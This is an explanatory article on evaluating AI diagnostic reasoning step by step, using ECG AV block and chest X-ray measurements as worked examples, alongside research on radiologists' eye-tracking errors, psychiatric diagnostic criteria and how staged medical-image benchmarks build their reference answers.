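# Step-by-Step Verification of Diagnostic Reasoning: Scoring Criterion Selection, Perception and Final Decision Separately

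## The steps of a diagnosis, and how a correct answer can rest on wrong ones

Step-by-step verification of diagnostic reasoning means scoring each step towards a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. The steps fall into three parts: choosing the rule that matters (criterion selection), seeing or measuring the evidence in the image or signal (perception), and concluding whether the diagnosis holds (the diagnostic decision). A test that scores these parts separately is a staged evaluation, and researchers now run such tests on AI models that interpret heart tracings and chest images.

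The simpler and more common practice is to score only the final answer. This gives end-point accuracy, the share of cases in which the final diagnosis is correct, however it was reached. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CXReasonBench*, object that most earlier tests of AI on medical images score only the final answer. They imagine a model that is asked to name the abnormal region of a chest image and answers that it is the cardiac region and that the heart appears enlarged. A radiologist might write the same, but the answer doesn't show whether the model located the heart, measured it, or applied any rule about how large a heart may be.

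### Heart tracings, chest images and the models that read them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from the skin. A technician attaches ten electrodes to the limbs and chest, and the machine combines their signals into twelve leads, each showing the same heartbeat from a different angle. The six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) show the heart's activity in a vertical plane, and the six chest leads (V1 to V6) show it in a horizontal one. A standard recording lasts ten seconds.

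On an electrocardiogram (ECG), a normal heartbeat begins with the P wave, a low bump produced as the electrical signal spreads through the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex, a sharp spike, follows as the signal spreads through the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The T wave comes last, as the ventricles recover electrically. Between the atria and the ventricles, the signal is briefly delayed at the atrioventricular (AV) node. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, so it includes that delay. *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025) gives its normal range in adults as 120 to 200 milliseconds (ms). ECG paper moves at 25 mm per second, and each small square represents 40 ms, according to the medical reference work StatPearls. The upper limit of normal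 is therefore five small squares, or one large square.

*Chest X-ray* (2024), a patient guide from American radiologists, explains that dense bone absorbs much of the radiation and appears white on the image, soft tissue such as the heart appears grey, and air appears black. A chest X-ray shows the heart, lungs, airways, blood vessels and chest bones, and is typically the first imaging test for a bad cough, chest pain or trouble breathing. It may not show small cancers, and it does not show blood clots in the lungs.

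A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can give it a picture of an ECG tracing and ask a question about it. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are general-purpose examples, and research groups have trained others specifically on ECGs or medical images. Conventional ECG software measures the intervals and applies written rules, so an engineer can trace its result back to a number. A vision-language model has learned from examples and has no hand-written rule that compares the PR interval with 200 ms. It can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation is also generated output and may not describe what led to the answer.

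Evaluators compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with reference answers, the answers that count as correct. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a staged benchmark for ECGs that covers 17 diagnoses. Lee and colleagues built a staged benchmark for chest X-rays that covers 12 diagnostic tasks.

### One recording, step by step

First-degree atrioventricular block is a convenient example because it has only two diagnostic criteria. Every signal from the atria reaches the ventricles, but late. The American *2018 Guideline on the Evaluation and Management of Patients With Bradycardia* (Kusumoto, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2018) requires a PR interval longer than 200 ms and a QRS complex after every P wave. It adds that "delay" would be more accurate than "block", since nothing is blocked. The condition can be a normal variant, an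 early sign of wear in the conduction system or a drug effect, and according to StatPearls it usually needs no treatment.

Suppose a recording has a PR interval of 240 ms and a QRS complex after every P wave. Oh and colleagues use the question "Does this ECG suggest the presence of first-degree AV block?" For this recording, the correct answer is yes.

The first step is criterion selection. A diagnostic criterion is a rule for which observation counts toward a diagnosis, and here the right one concerns the PR interval. Most other ECG measurements matter for other diagnoses. For example, a QRS complex of 120 ms or more is a criterion for bundle branch block, a conduction fault further down, in the ventricles. A student who has never seen an ECG could get this step right from a textbook, because it doesn't require looking at the recording.

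Perception requires the recording. The model has to report whether a finding is present, meaning an observable feature of the case that a criterion refers to, such as a prolonged PR interval. It then has to ground the finding by showing where it lies in the image or signal, or what value it measures. Here, that means pointing to the stretch of tracing between the start of a P wave and the start of the next QRS complex, counting six small squares, and reporting 240 ms. Evaluators ask for the grounding as well as the finding because a model can easily produce the sentence "the PR interval is prolonged". On a balanced set, random yes/no answers would be right about half the time, whereas a value or location is harder to guess correctly.

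The diagnostic decision is the step from the findings to a conclusion: the diagnosis holds, does not hold, or needs more evidence. With a measured PR interval of 240 ms and no dropped beats, first-degree AV block holds. This step is simple because "prolonged PR interval" and "first-degree AV block" mean nearly the same thing, but it is harder for other diagnoses. Complete left bundle branch block requires a QRS complex of at least 120 ms, but so does complete right bundle branch block. A model that has correctly found only a wide QRS complex should answer that it needs more evidence, then check for other findings, such as broad, notched waves in leads I, aVL, V5 and V6. Oh and colleagues design their test around the possible need for more evidence, by repeating a loop of four questions for each finding.

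Reading a chest X-ray involves the same three parts. To decide whether a heart is enlarged, a radiologist can use the cardiothoracic ratio as the criterion. This is the greatest width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, and a ratio above 0.5 on an image taken from back to front counts as enlarged. Perception means finding the edges of the heart and chest and measuring between them. If the heart spans 1,350 pixels and the chest 2,500 (invented figures), the ratio is 0.54, and the decision is that the heart is enlarged. Radiologists have long sorted their own mistakes in a similar way.

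### Other ways to arrive at "yes"

A model that gets each of these steps right has reached its answer by sound reasoning. Several unsound chains of reasoning also lead to the correct answer for the recording with the 240 ms interval.

The model may choose the right criterion but misread the value. Suppose it places the start of the P wave one small square too early and reads 280 ms. Since 280 is also above 200, the answer is still yes, and the mistake does not affect the score.

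A model may also apply a wrong criterion. Because "heart block" sounds like something that slows the heart, it might have learned the rule that a slow pulse means AV block. If this patient's heart beats 46 times a minute, the rule gives the correct answer, yes. But in the guideline, a rate below 50 is a criterion for sinus bradycardia, a slow rhythm that starts in the heart's own pacemaker. First-degree block does not by itself slow the heart, as Prague ICU's *First-degree atrioventricular (AV) block* points out. Two errors can also cancel. If a model uses 120 ms, the limit for the QRS complex, as the limit for the PR interval and then misreads the interval as 150 ms, it also answers yes.

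A third possibility is that the model relies on a global visual impression. It answers yes because the tracing as a whole resembles tracings labeled "first-degree AV block" in the training data, without doing anything that corresponds to measuring an interval. It is hard to tell from outside what the resemblance consists of. It may well include the long gap before the QRS complex, but it may also include something that merely tended to accompany the diagnosis in those tracings, such as the age of the patients or the way one hospital printed its recordings.

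The model may also guess. Random guessing scores about 50% on yes/no questions. Oh and colleagues aimed for 100 cases with each diagnosis and 100 without it from each of their two data sources. With an even split, a model that always answers yes also scores 50%. If only 10 of 100 patients had the condition, a model that always answered no would score 90%.

### What the final score adds together

End-point accuracy puts all of these answers into one number:

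end-point accuracy = share right by a sound chain + share right by any other route

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 200 cases and gets 160 right, so its end-point accuracy is 80%. In 120 of the cases, it chose the right criterion, read the recording correctly and drew the right conclusion. These sound chains account for 60 percentage points of its accuracy, and other routes account for the remaining 20. A quarter of its correct answers, 40 of 160, therefore rest on a wrong step or on no supporting reasoning. Another model could also score 80% with 20 points from sound chains and 60 from other routes, and nobody could tell the two models apart from the final score alone.

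It is tempting to correct for luck and leave it at that. The invented figures do fit a model that reasons soundly through 120 cases and tosses a coin for the remaining 80, since the coin would get about 40 of those right. Write *A* for end-point accuracy and *S* for the share right by a sound chain. If every other answer is a coin toss, then

*A* = *S* + (1 − *S*)/2, which gives *S* = 2*A* − 1

and an accuracy of 80% yields a sound share of 60%. The trouble is the assumption. A model that works entirely by global impression, and whose impressions are right four times in five, also has an *A* of 80%. Its true *S* is zero, and the formula still returns 60%. The final score sets a ceiling on the sound share and no floor under it.

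The 40 wrong answers are just as uninformative, because each could come from a wrong rule, a misread interval or a bad conclusion from good evidence. Telling these errors apart requires questions about each step. Even then, a correct answer about a step is evidence that the model can perform it, which is weaker than evidence that the model used it to reach the diagnosis.

### Why the route matters

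A model's route to a diagnosis matters mostly because new patients differ from the test cases, and each route then fails on different cases. The table applies three fixed routes to the original recording and three further ones. The second recording, with a PR interval of 300 ms at 78 beats a minute, is Prague ICU's published example. The others are invented. In all four, a QRS complex follows every P wave.

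| Recording | Correct answer | Sound chain | Reads the interval 40 ms too long | Takes a rate below 50 as the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR 240 ms, rate 46 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PR 300 ms, rate 78 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| PR 180 ms, rate 70 | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| PR 150 ms, rate 46 | No | No | No | **Yes** |

*Bold marks a wrong answer.*

The misreading does harm only near the limit, to patients whose true interval lies between 160 and 200 ms, so a test made up of clear-cut cases would rarely reveal it. The wrong criterion fails far from the limit, on any patient whose pulse and PR interval do not happen to lead to the same diagnosis. There is no column for the coin because it fails at the same rate everywhere, and none for the global impression because nobody can predict where it will fail. The global impression may be correct on all four recordings and then fail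 when a hospital changes the layout of its printouts.

The repairs also differ. If a model applies the wrong rule, its developer can state the right one in the question or train the model on more cardiology text. Neither will help a model that already has the rule but misreads the tracing. That model needs sharper images, training on recordings in which experts have marked the waves, or a separate program to do the measuring. If a model reads 240 ms and still labels the interval normal, the error is in the decision. A developer who sees only the final score may spend months training a model on textbook criteria it could already state.

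How a model reaches a diagnosis determines what a doctor can check. Oh and colleagues argue that a diagnostic label is not enough in medicine, and that doctors need the reasoning and evidence behind it. If a model reports a PR interval of 240 ms in lead II, the doctor can count six small squares and agree or disagree within seconds. If the model offers only an impression, the doctor has to rely on its record with earlier patients. That record is a real reason for trust, but only to the extent that the new patient resembles the earlier ones. Doctors take shortcuts too, and Oh and colleagues concede that an experienced clinician may confirm a diagnosis from one highly certain finding without going through the remaining criteria.

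Even correct steps don't settle every case. A PR interval of 205 ms exceeds the limit by an eighth of a millimetre on paper, less than a careful reader can measure by eye, and Oh and colleagues left such borderline recordings out of their benchmark. But when the steps can be checked, a reviewer can catch an omission before it causes harm. In Mobitz II second-degree block, some P waves have no QRS complex after them, and the PR interval of the conducted beats stays constant and may be long. If that interval is long, a model that checks it but skips the guideline's second condition will call this first-degree block, which usually needs no treatment. Kusumoto and colleagues recommend a permanent pacemaker for Mobitz II with no reversible or harmless cause, whether or not the patient has symptoms.

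## How human diagnostic errors were sorted into stages

A doctor's wrong diagnosis, like an AI model's, gives little clue to which step failed. Radiology researchers looked for the faulty step by tracking readers' eye movements, and psychiatrists by asking why two colleagues had diagnosed the same patient differently.

### Sorting misses by gaze time

The radiology work began with lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. Clinicians often miss a nodule on a chest X-ray that is plain to see once someone points it out, so poor images cannot explain every miss. In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched X-rays and sorted the missed nodules into three groups. In a search error, the clinician never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, the clinician looks at it too briefly to recognise it. In a decision error,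 the clinician looks long enough to recognise it but does not report it.

The method works because eyes move in jumps. They rest on a spot for a fraction of a second, which is a fixation, and then leap to another. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find when reading mammograms?*, applied the rule to breast X-rays as follows:

1. An eye tracker records where each fixation falls and how long it lasts.
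2. The researchers draw a box around the lesion and a circle around its centre, with a radius of 1.5 degrees of visual angle (about 1.3 cm on a screen half a metre away). They use whichever is more generous.
3. If the reader missed the lesion and no fixation fell inside that region, the miss is a search error.
4. If any did, the researchers add up their durations. A total below 480 ms makes the miss a recognition error, and a longer total makes it a decision error.

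Two glances of 200 and 250 ms thus count as a recognition error, and a third glance of 100 ms would turn the same miss into a decision error. The threshold is based on the idea that recognition takes a minimum time, and that anyone who looks for longer has noticed something and is weighing it. Later accounts give different values for the original threshold. Wolfe and colleagues put it at 480 ms, while Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give 600 ms within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.

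| Study | Images | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundel and colleagues, 1978 | Chest X-rays | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Krupinski, 1996, experts | Breast X-rays | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Krupinski, 1996, novices | Breast X-rays | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2021 | Breast X-rays | 34% | 27% | 39% |

The similarity between the expert rows is weaker evidence than it seems. Elizabeth Krupinski's three experts missed eight cancers in total, so 25% is only two cancers. Wolfe and colleagues had 17 readers and 80 images, 60 of which showed a mass, but each reading ended at the first click. A reader who clicked on a harmless spot could not go on to find the real mass, which probably inflated the search errors. Among misses without such a click, the split was 25%, 25% and 50%.

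The proportions also change with the type of image. According to the review *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (2019), decision errors were relatively rare when radiologists looked for lung cancer on computed tomography (CT), which produces a stack of cross-sections instead of one flat picture. In a simulated flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors, and search errors hardly occurred.

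### Radiologists, radiographers and novices

Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues (2006), in *Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection*, compared readers with different amounts of training by showing 120 chest X-rays to eight radiologists, eight radiographers (who take the images) and eight first-year radiography students. The images contained 81 nodules, 5 to 20 mm across. Readers had no time limit. They had to rate their confidence and mark where each nodule lay, so someone who called an image abnormal but marked the wrong place had still missed the nodule.

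*Categories of observer error from eye tracking and AFROC data* (2004), an earlier report on the experiment, states that the radiologists missed 41% of the nodules and the novices 45%. The radiographers missed 47% before a six-month course in reading chest X-rays and 42% after it. The earlier report says all eight radiographers took the second test, but the later one says five did. Decision errors were the main cause of missed nodules in every group, and search errors accounted for a minority.

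The earlier report's summary gives no percentages for the error types, but the gaze times Manning and colleagues measured give a rough idea of the proportions. When radiologists and novices looked at a nodule but failed to report it, their gaze stayed on it for more than half a second in about 80% of cases in both groups. This hesitation could last up to 4.75 seconds for radiologists and 8 seconds for novices.

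CT makes searching harder because the reader has to scroll through the depth of the chest. In *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules on CT Scans*, Rubin and colleagues (2015) gave 13 radiologists 40 lung scans containing a total of 157 randomly placed artificial nodules, each 5 mm wide. The researchers counted tissue as searched if it lay within 50 pixels, roughly 3 cm, of where the radiologist was looking. The radiologists spent an average of 3 minutes 16 seconds on each scan and searched 26.7% of the lung. Their sensitivity, the share of nodules they found, ranged from 0.30 to 0.73.

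Rubin and colleagues did not separate recognition from decision, but their design allows a simple breakdown:

sensitivity = share of nodules in the searched tissue × share of those that the reader reported

The least successful reader searched tissue containing 100 of the 157 nodules and reported 47 of those 100, so the share of all nodules reported was 0.64 × 0.47 = 0.30. Searching the whole lung at the same success rate would have raised the count from 47 to about 74, provided the other nodules were no harder to see. Reporting every nodule in the tissue already searched would have raised it to 100.

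### Does a long look mean a decision?

Eye tracking measures where a person looked and for how long. "Recognition" and "decision" errors are interpretations of those measurements, and they depend heavily on the cut-off time used to separate them. In Manning and colleagues' data, raising the cut-off from half a second to one second reduces the share of decision errors among the radiologists' timed misses from about 80% to 50%. Some misses count as decision errors under either cut-off. Manning, Ethell and Donovan, in *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), used a cut-off of about one second, and 65% of the misses still exceeded it. The four radiologists whose eyes they tracked had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average. It is hard to believe that a trained reader looks at a spot for three seconds without noticing it.

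Shorter looks are harder to interpret. In *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) object that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off for gaze time may put errors in the wrong group. They describe an experiment in which radiologists talked through their search while reading chest X-rays. Based on what they said, fewer of the misses were decision errors than gaze time had suggested. But talking also reduced the number of misses, so it may have changed how they read. Physicians have also answered Oh and colleagues' ECG questions, which address each step directly and could change how they read in the same way.

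The boundary between search and recognition is no firmer, because an eye tracker cannot measure how much a person takes in around the point of gaze. Wolfe and colleagues found that even when a reader's eyes were within 2 degrees of a mass, the eyes moved to it in the next three jumps only about a third of the time. Researchers may therefore count a gaze that lands near a mass as a look at it, even if the reader never took it in.

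Rubin and colleagues' figures suggest a problem with the order of the stages. Their readers searched about a quarter of the lung, yet between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules fell within the searched tissue. The nodules probably attracted the readers' eyes, so some detection happened before the search reached them. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite this result when they argue that experts learn which areas they can skip, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the nodules lay at random places. Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, reports that researchers have rearranged the original sequence so that a global impression comes first and guides the search.

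*Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2025) challenges the meaning of a recognition error. Six radiologists and six people with no medical training looked for nodules in 18 chest CTs, half of them normal. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average. But they looked at the missed nodules for an average of 228 ms, compared with 175 ms for the same locations in normal scans, and their pupils were larger, a sign of arousal. The untrained group showed no significant difference on either measure.

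Both averages are far below 480 ms, so a typical look of this kind would count as a recognition error. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' visual system had detected the nodules without their being aware of it. If so, the category includes readers who detected a nodule unconsciously as well as those who didn't detect it at all. The study is small, and 53 ms is a slight difference. Gaze time also cannot establish that a reader was unaware of a nodule, because someone who suspected one and immediately dismissed it might look for just as long. Still, the result makes it unsafe to treat a short look as proof that perception failed.

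### Repairs based on gaze

The three groups of errors suggested different remedies. For search errors, the obvious remedy is to teach readers to cover the image in a fixed order. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, report that this increased coverage of chest X-rays but did not help readers find more nodules. The lack of improvement in detection fits the evidence that incomplete search causes only a minority of misses on flat chest X-rays. Readers trained to search systematically also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 44.7%, against 60.3% with unsystematic training.

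Another approach is to send readers back to places where they lingered without reporting anything. Van De Luecht and Reed found that performance rose by 16% when readers got a second look guided by their own gaze times. This approach can be used without knowing whether the original error was one of recognition or decision, provided that long, unreported looks fall on nodules often enough to be worth checking. Wu and Wolfe note that in other settings, telling people where they have looked brought little benefit.

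Manning and colleagues proposed an even simpler aid, which was to tell readers that a feature they look at for more than two seconds is "probably not innocent". In their data, readers were wrong every time they dismissed a spot after looking at it for more than three seconds. The advice is doubtful at two seconds. The radiologists looked that long at about 20% of the nodules they missed, but also at roughly 5% of the spots they correctly dismissed, and correct dismissals are much more common. With 50 misses and 1,000 correct dismissals (invented numbers), the warning would apply to 10 nodules and 50 harmless spots.

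None of these experiments tested criterion selection, because the researchers had told everyone what to look for. But one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe suggests how much that instruction matters. Twenty-four radiologists searched CT scans for nodules, which are small, white and round, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla. Twenty of them failed to notice it, although their eyes rested on it for 329 ms on average.

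### Criteria and observations in psychiatry

Psychiatrists in the 1960s, by contrast, could all see and hear the patient but had no agreed rules for turning what they observed into a diagnosis. They also had no scan or blood test to show who was right, so researchers measured how often two psychiatrists agreed. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), two psychiatrists independently examined each of 153 patients and chose the same specific diagnosis for 54% of them. When both said they were certain, agreement rose to 81%.

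In a companion paper of the same year, *The Psychiatric Nomenclature*, Ward and colleagues examined why the pairs disagreed. The psychiatrists discussed 40 cases on which they had differed and identified the main cause of each disagreement. They attributed 5% of the disagreements to patients giving the two interviewers different accounts, and 32.5% to differences between the psychiatrists, such as how they interviewed or how much weight they gave a symptom. They attributed the remaining 62.5% to the diagnostic system, which had unclear criteria and forced them to choose one category for patients who fitted several. Because the psychiatrists were judging their own disagreements, they had some reason to blame the system rather than themselves.

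Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1975), in *Clinical Criteria for Psychiatric Diagnosis and DSM-III*, gave the causes names that psychiatrists still use. Observation variance arises when clinicians notice different things in the same patient, as when only one of two psychiatrists watching an interview notices that the patient's speech is slow. Criterion variance arises when they apply different rules for including or excluding a diagnosis. For example, both may note ten days of low mood, but one diagnoses depression while the other requires two weeks. Spitzer and colleagues considered criterion variance the largest source of unreliability in psychiatric diagnosis.

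Disagreement over criteria was also the easiest to fix, because it required written rules rather than better observation or interviewing. A group at Washington University in St. Louis had already published such rules, the Feighner criteria, in 1972. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* traces them to systematic interview studies that began in Boston in the late 1940s. Spitzer, Endicott and Robins expanded them into the Research Diagnostic Criteria and urged the American Psychiatric Association to include explicit criteria in the next edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III.

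The association did so in 1980, in DSM-III. The previous edition had described depression in a short paragraph. DSM-III required low mood or loss of interest, plus at least four of eight listed symptoms, nearly every day for at least two weeks. Most researchers eventually switched to its criteria, according to Current Contents' *This Week's Citation Classic* (1989).

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes the main aim of DSM-III as showing that explicit criteria could improve agreement between clinicians. To measure this, its developers used kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

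κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two clinicians each diagnose depression in half of their patients, they would be expected to agree half the time by chance. An observed agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.6.

Written criteria did little to reduce observation variance, because a clinician who overlooks slow speech will overlook it under any manual. To reduce it, psychiatrists turned to training and to structured interviews, in which every clinician asks the same questions. A high kappa also does not show that a diagnosis is correct. If the manual set the wrong duration for depression, two careful clinicians could follow it, agree on every patient and misdiagnose the same ones.

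## Where the correct answer for each step comes from

Public collections of ECGs or chest X-rays typically include a diagnosis for each recording or image and little else. They don't include the start of the P wave or the width of the heart, so researchers who want to score those steps have to produce the reference answers themselves. Marking every case by hand would take doctors far too long. The ECG benchmark built by Oh and colleagues, for example, has more than 72,000 questions. Researchers therefore automated most of the work for the four benchmarks described here. The benchmarks differ in how this was done and in how much of the result a doctor checked.

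### Measuring the ECG signal

Oh and colleagues wrote a program that works from the raw signal to a diagnosis:

1. A neural network goes through each of the twelve leads and labels every stretch as P wave, QRS complex, T wave or background.
2. Post-processing rules correct the labels. The program searches again for missed P waves, using the average P wave in the same lead as a template. It allows one T wave per heartbeat, and it accepts a wave only if at least 4 of the 12 leads show it at the same time.
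3. The program measures the length and height of the waves and the intervals between them.
4. It converts the measurements into findings. A PR interval above 200 ms in most beats becomes "prolonged PR interval".
5. It follows a logic diagram from the findings to a diagnosis. Oh and colleagues drew these diagrams for 17 diagnoses from established guidelines, and three specialists in internal medicine checked them.

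The second search matters most for P waves with no QRS complex after them, which the network often misses. Without these P waves, the program could not distinguish the more serious forms of AV block from first-degree block.

Oh and colleagues tested the wave detection on a database in which experts had marked the waves. Recall is the share of the experts' marks that the program found, and precision is the share of its detections that matched a mark.

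| Wave | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| P wave | 97.8% | 93.7% |
| QRS complex | 100% | 100% |
| T wave | 99.6% | 99.2% |

P-wave precision was slightly higher, about 94.3%, before the post-processing. Oh and colleagues attribute the drop to the database, whose experts left some P waves unmarked, so finding them counts as an error. That may well explain the drop, but it doesn't explain the false detections the network was already making.

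The table is also weaker evidence about measurement than it looks. Following an industry standard, Oh and colleagues counted a detection as correct if it fell within 150 ms of the expert's mark. A program that placed the start of the P wave 60 ms too early would measure a 180 ms PR interval as 240 ms, and the detection would still count as correct. But the benchmark tests whether models can place the duration of a QRS complex within a 10 ms range, such as 120 to 130 ms. The reference answers therefore have to be right to within about 10 ms, which a test with a 150 ms tolerance cannot show.

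Oh and colleagues added two safeguards. The first was to keep a recording only if the program's diagnosis matched the label in the source dataset. This removes many gross errors, because a wrong diagnosis survives only if the label is wrong in the same way. But the filter doesn't check the individual steps. If the program measures a 125 ms QRS complex as 155 ms, the complex is still wide, the diagnosis still matches, and the wrong value stays in as the reference answer.

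The other safeguard was human review. The three specialists examined 147 of the 6,443 cases, one for each route through the logic diagrams in each of the two source datasets. They checked the findings, leads, wave positions and measured values, and gave one joint verdict per case. Oh and colleagues reviewed the remaining cases under the specialists' supervision and replaced any that failed.

A reviewer who sees the program's answer may accept it too easily. Better evidence comes from two physicians who took the test without seeing the program's output. On 147 cases chosen in the same way, they picked the program's range for 93% to 100% of the measurement questions, depending on the physician and the dataset. Although only two physicians took the test, their agreement with the program makes large, frequent measurement errors unlikely.

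### Measuring organs on a chest X-ray

Lee and colleagues produced their reference answers with a program called CheXStruct. A segmentation model first marks the pixels belonging to each organ or bone, and each marked area is called a mask. CheXStruct uses the masks to locate landmarks such as the left and right edges of the heart, then calculates a ratio or angle and compares it with a threshold.

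For the cardiothoracic ratio, the landmarks are four horizontal positions. Suppose the heart mask runs from pixel 980 to pixel 2,210 and the chest from pixel 310 to pixel 2,730 (invented figures):

heart width = 2,210 − 980 = 1,230 pixels

chest width = 2,730 − 310 = 2,420 pixels

ratio = 1,230 / 2,420 = 0.51

That is above the limit of 0.50, so the heart counts as enlarged. This one calculation supplies the reference answers for several steps: which structures to look at, what value to report and what to conclude.

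This example is so close to the limit that a small error in the mask would reverse the answer. If the mask placed one edge of the heart 30 pixels further in, the ratio would be 0.496 and the heart would be classed as normal. The segmentation model's heart masks score 0.97 on the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap on which 1 is perfect. A mask that covers the whole heart plus an extra 6% would also score 0.97 (2 / (1 + 1.06)). If all of the extra area widened the heart, a true ratio of 0.48 would be measured as 0.51.

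Lee and colleagues discard images with implausible masks. For the heart, they compare the mask with a box drawn around the heart in another dataset and drop the image if the two disagree. A clinical expert then checked the masks for all 1,200 benchmark cases and judged 1,198 good. The other two had minor faults that did not affect the measurement. An expert would notice a mask that spilled into the liver, but could easily miss an edge 30 pixels off on an image nearly 3,000 pixels wide.

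Some textbook rules cannot be applied to these images at all. The mediastinum is the space between the lungs, and radiologists traditionally call it widened if it measures more than 8 cm at the level of the aortic arch. The images come without pixel spacing, the real distance that each pixel covers. A mediastinum 400 pixels wide measures 6 cm if each pixel covers 0.15 mm and 10 cm if each covers 0.25 mm. Lee and colleagues replaced the rule with the width of the mediastinum divided by the width of the chest at the same level. If the chest is 1,600 pixels wide and each pixel covers *s* millimetres, then

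400*s* / 1,600*s* = 0.25

and the unknown spacing cancels out.

The ratio can disagree with the 8 cm rule it replaced. Suppose a broad-chested patient has a mediastinum 8.5 cm wide in a 32 cm chest, and a slight patient has one 7.5 cm wide in a 25 cm chest. The 8 cm rule flags only the first patient, but the patients' ratios are 0.27 and 0.30, so any threshold between those values flags only the second. Seven of the 12 tasks rely on criteria that Lee and colleagues worked out with clinicians in this way. A model can't be expected to know these criteria from a textbook, so the test gives it the new rule before the measurement step.

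No textbook gives thresholds for new ratios either. Two radiologists and a radiation oncologist set them by looking at sample images grouped by measured value and deciding which groups were normal. Unlike Oh and colleagues, Lee and colleagues did not also require the result to match a diagnosis from another source, so a badly placed threshold would directly make reference answers wrong. One of their tasks checks the angle of the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. The normal range is 40 to 80 degrees. Of the 122,085 images that passed quality control for this task, CheXStruct classed 76% as abnormal. That seems too many even for hospital patients, so the measurement or the threshold may be wrong.

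### Lesion outlines with deliberate errors

CheXStruct's masks show only organs. Pneumonia has no fixed place or shape, so a program cannot find it by measuring the distance between two organs. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides reference answers for an enlarged heart and six lung findings, including pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Each answer depends on an outline of the abnormal area.

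The candidate outlines came from an earlier, automatically generated dataset. Choi and colleagues had a model redraw them more smoothly, and six medical experts then kept only those that traced the lesion precisely. The experts also confirmed which images were free of the lesion. Accepting or rejecting an outline is much quicker than drawing one, but it limits the benchmark to lesions that a model had already outlined well. Lesions with blurred edges, which are hard for radiologists too, are probably underrepresented.

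A test of perception also needs wrong outlines, which Choi and colleagues made by distorting the correct ones. They used SAM3, a general segmentation model that a user steers by marking points to include or exclude, and gave it the expert-approved outline and a few extra points. Points marked "include" just outside the lesion made the outline bulge outwards, and points marked "exclude" just inside it made the outline shrink. Each outline received one to three such changes, in separate regions of the lung so that they did not interfere with each other.

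Because the researchers introduce the error themselves, they know the reference answer from the start and don't need an expert to find the error. For example, if the program has pushed the outline outwards at the bottom of the left lung, the correct revision is to pull it back there. When a model has to choose the corrected outline, the wrong options are other deformed versions of the same outline.

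Whether an error matters is a judgment, even though its location is certain. The model must decide whether an outline needs "major revision", and the reference answer is yes for every deformed outline. If a deformation is too slight for a radiologist to care about, a model that accepts the outline is right but is marked wrong. Choi and colleagues guarded against this by dividing all 10,400 questions among the six experts, who corrected answers that conflicted with their clinical judgment. Each question had only one reviewer, so this check doesn't measure how often two experts would agree on what counts as major.

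The program also computes descriptions of the lesion from its outline. Severity, for example, is the share of the lung that the lesion covers, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds. A lesion covering 40% of the lung falls in the middle band, however ill the patient is. This rule makes the answer reproducible, but it gives "severity" a narrower meaning than it has on a ward.

### Reference traces written by a model

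Segmentation and measurement work only for steps that can be expressed as geometry. To get reference steps for many kinds of questions, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, had a model write them. They took questions with known answers from four existing datasets of medical images, and Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a reasoning trace for each in three parts: what the image shows, what medical knowledge applies and how the two lead to an answer. For a brain scan, the three parts might be that fluid appears bright, that fluid is bright on T2-weighted magnetic resonance images and dark on T1-weighted ones, and that the scan is therefore T2-weighted.

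A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, then filtered the traces. To pass, a trace had to contain all three parts, keep them separate, and support the known answer without contradicting it. Yang and colleagues kept the 7,031 cases that passed.

Neither criterion tests whether the intermediate steps are true. The second measures only the end-point accuracy of the reference answers. In one published example, an X-ray shows a hip injury in a teenage athlete, and the question is which muscle caused it. The reference trace describes a fragment of bone torn off the right side of the pelvis, lists where six groups of muscles attach, and concludes that the muscle is the rectus femoris. Only one of the six attachments is needed to reach the answer. If the model had got the other five wrong, or had placed the fragment on the left, the trace would still have supported the correct muscle and could have met both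 criteria.

The filter also affects which questions remain. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote its traces without being given the answers, so a trace that supports the known answer generally means the model solved the problem. The filter therefore tended to remove questions that were too hard for the model or on which it had a blind spot.

Two annotators with medical backgrounds later judged a 10% sample of the tested models' answers and reasoning steps. They agreed with the judge model, again Qwen3.5-27B, on 94% of the answers and about 90% to 92% of the steps. This is good evidence that the judge marks much as a person would, but the comparison did not test the reference traces.

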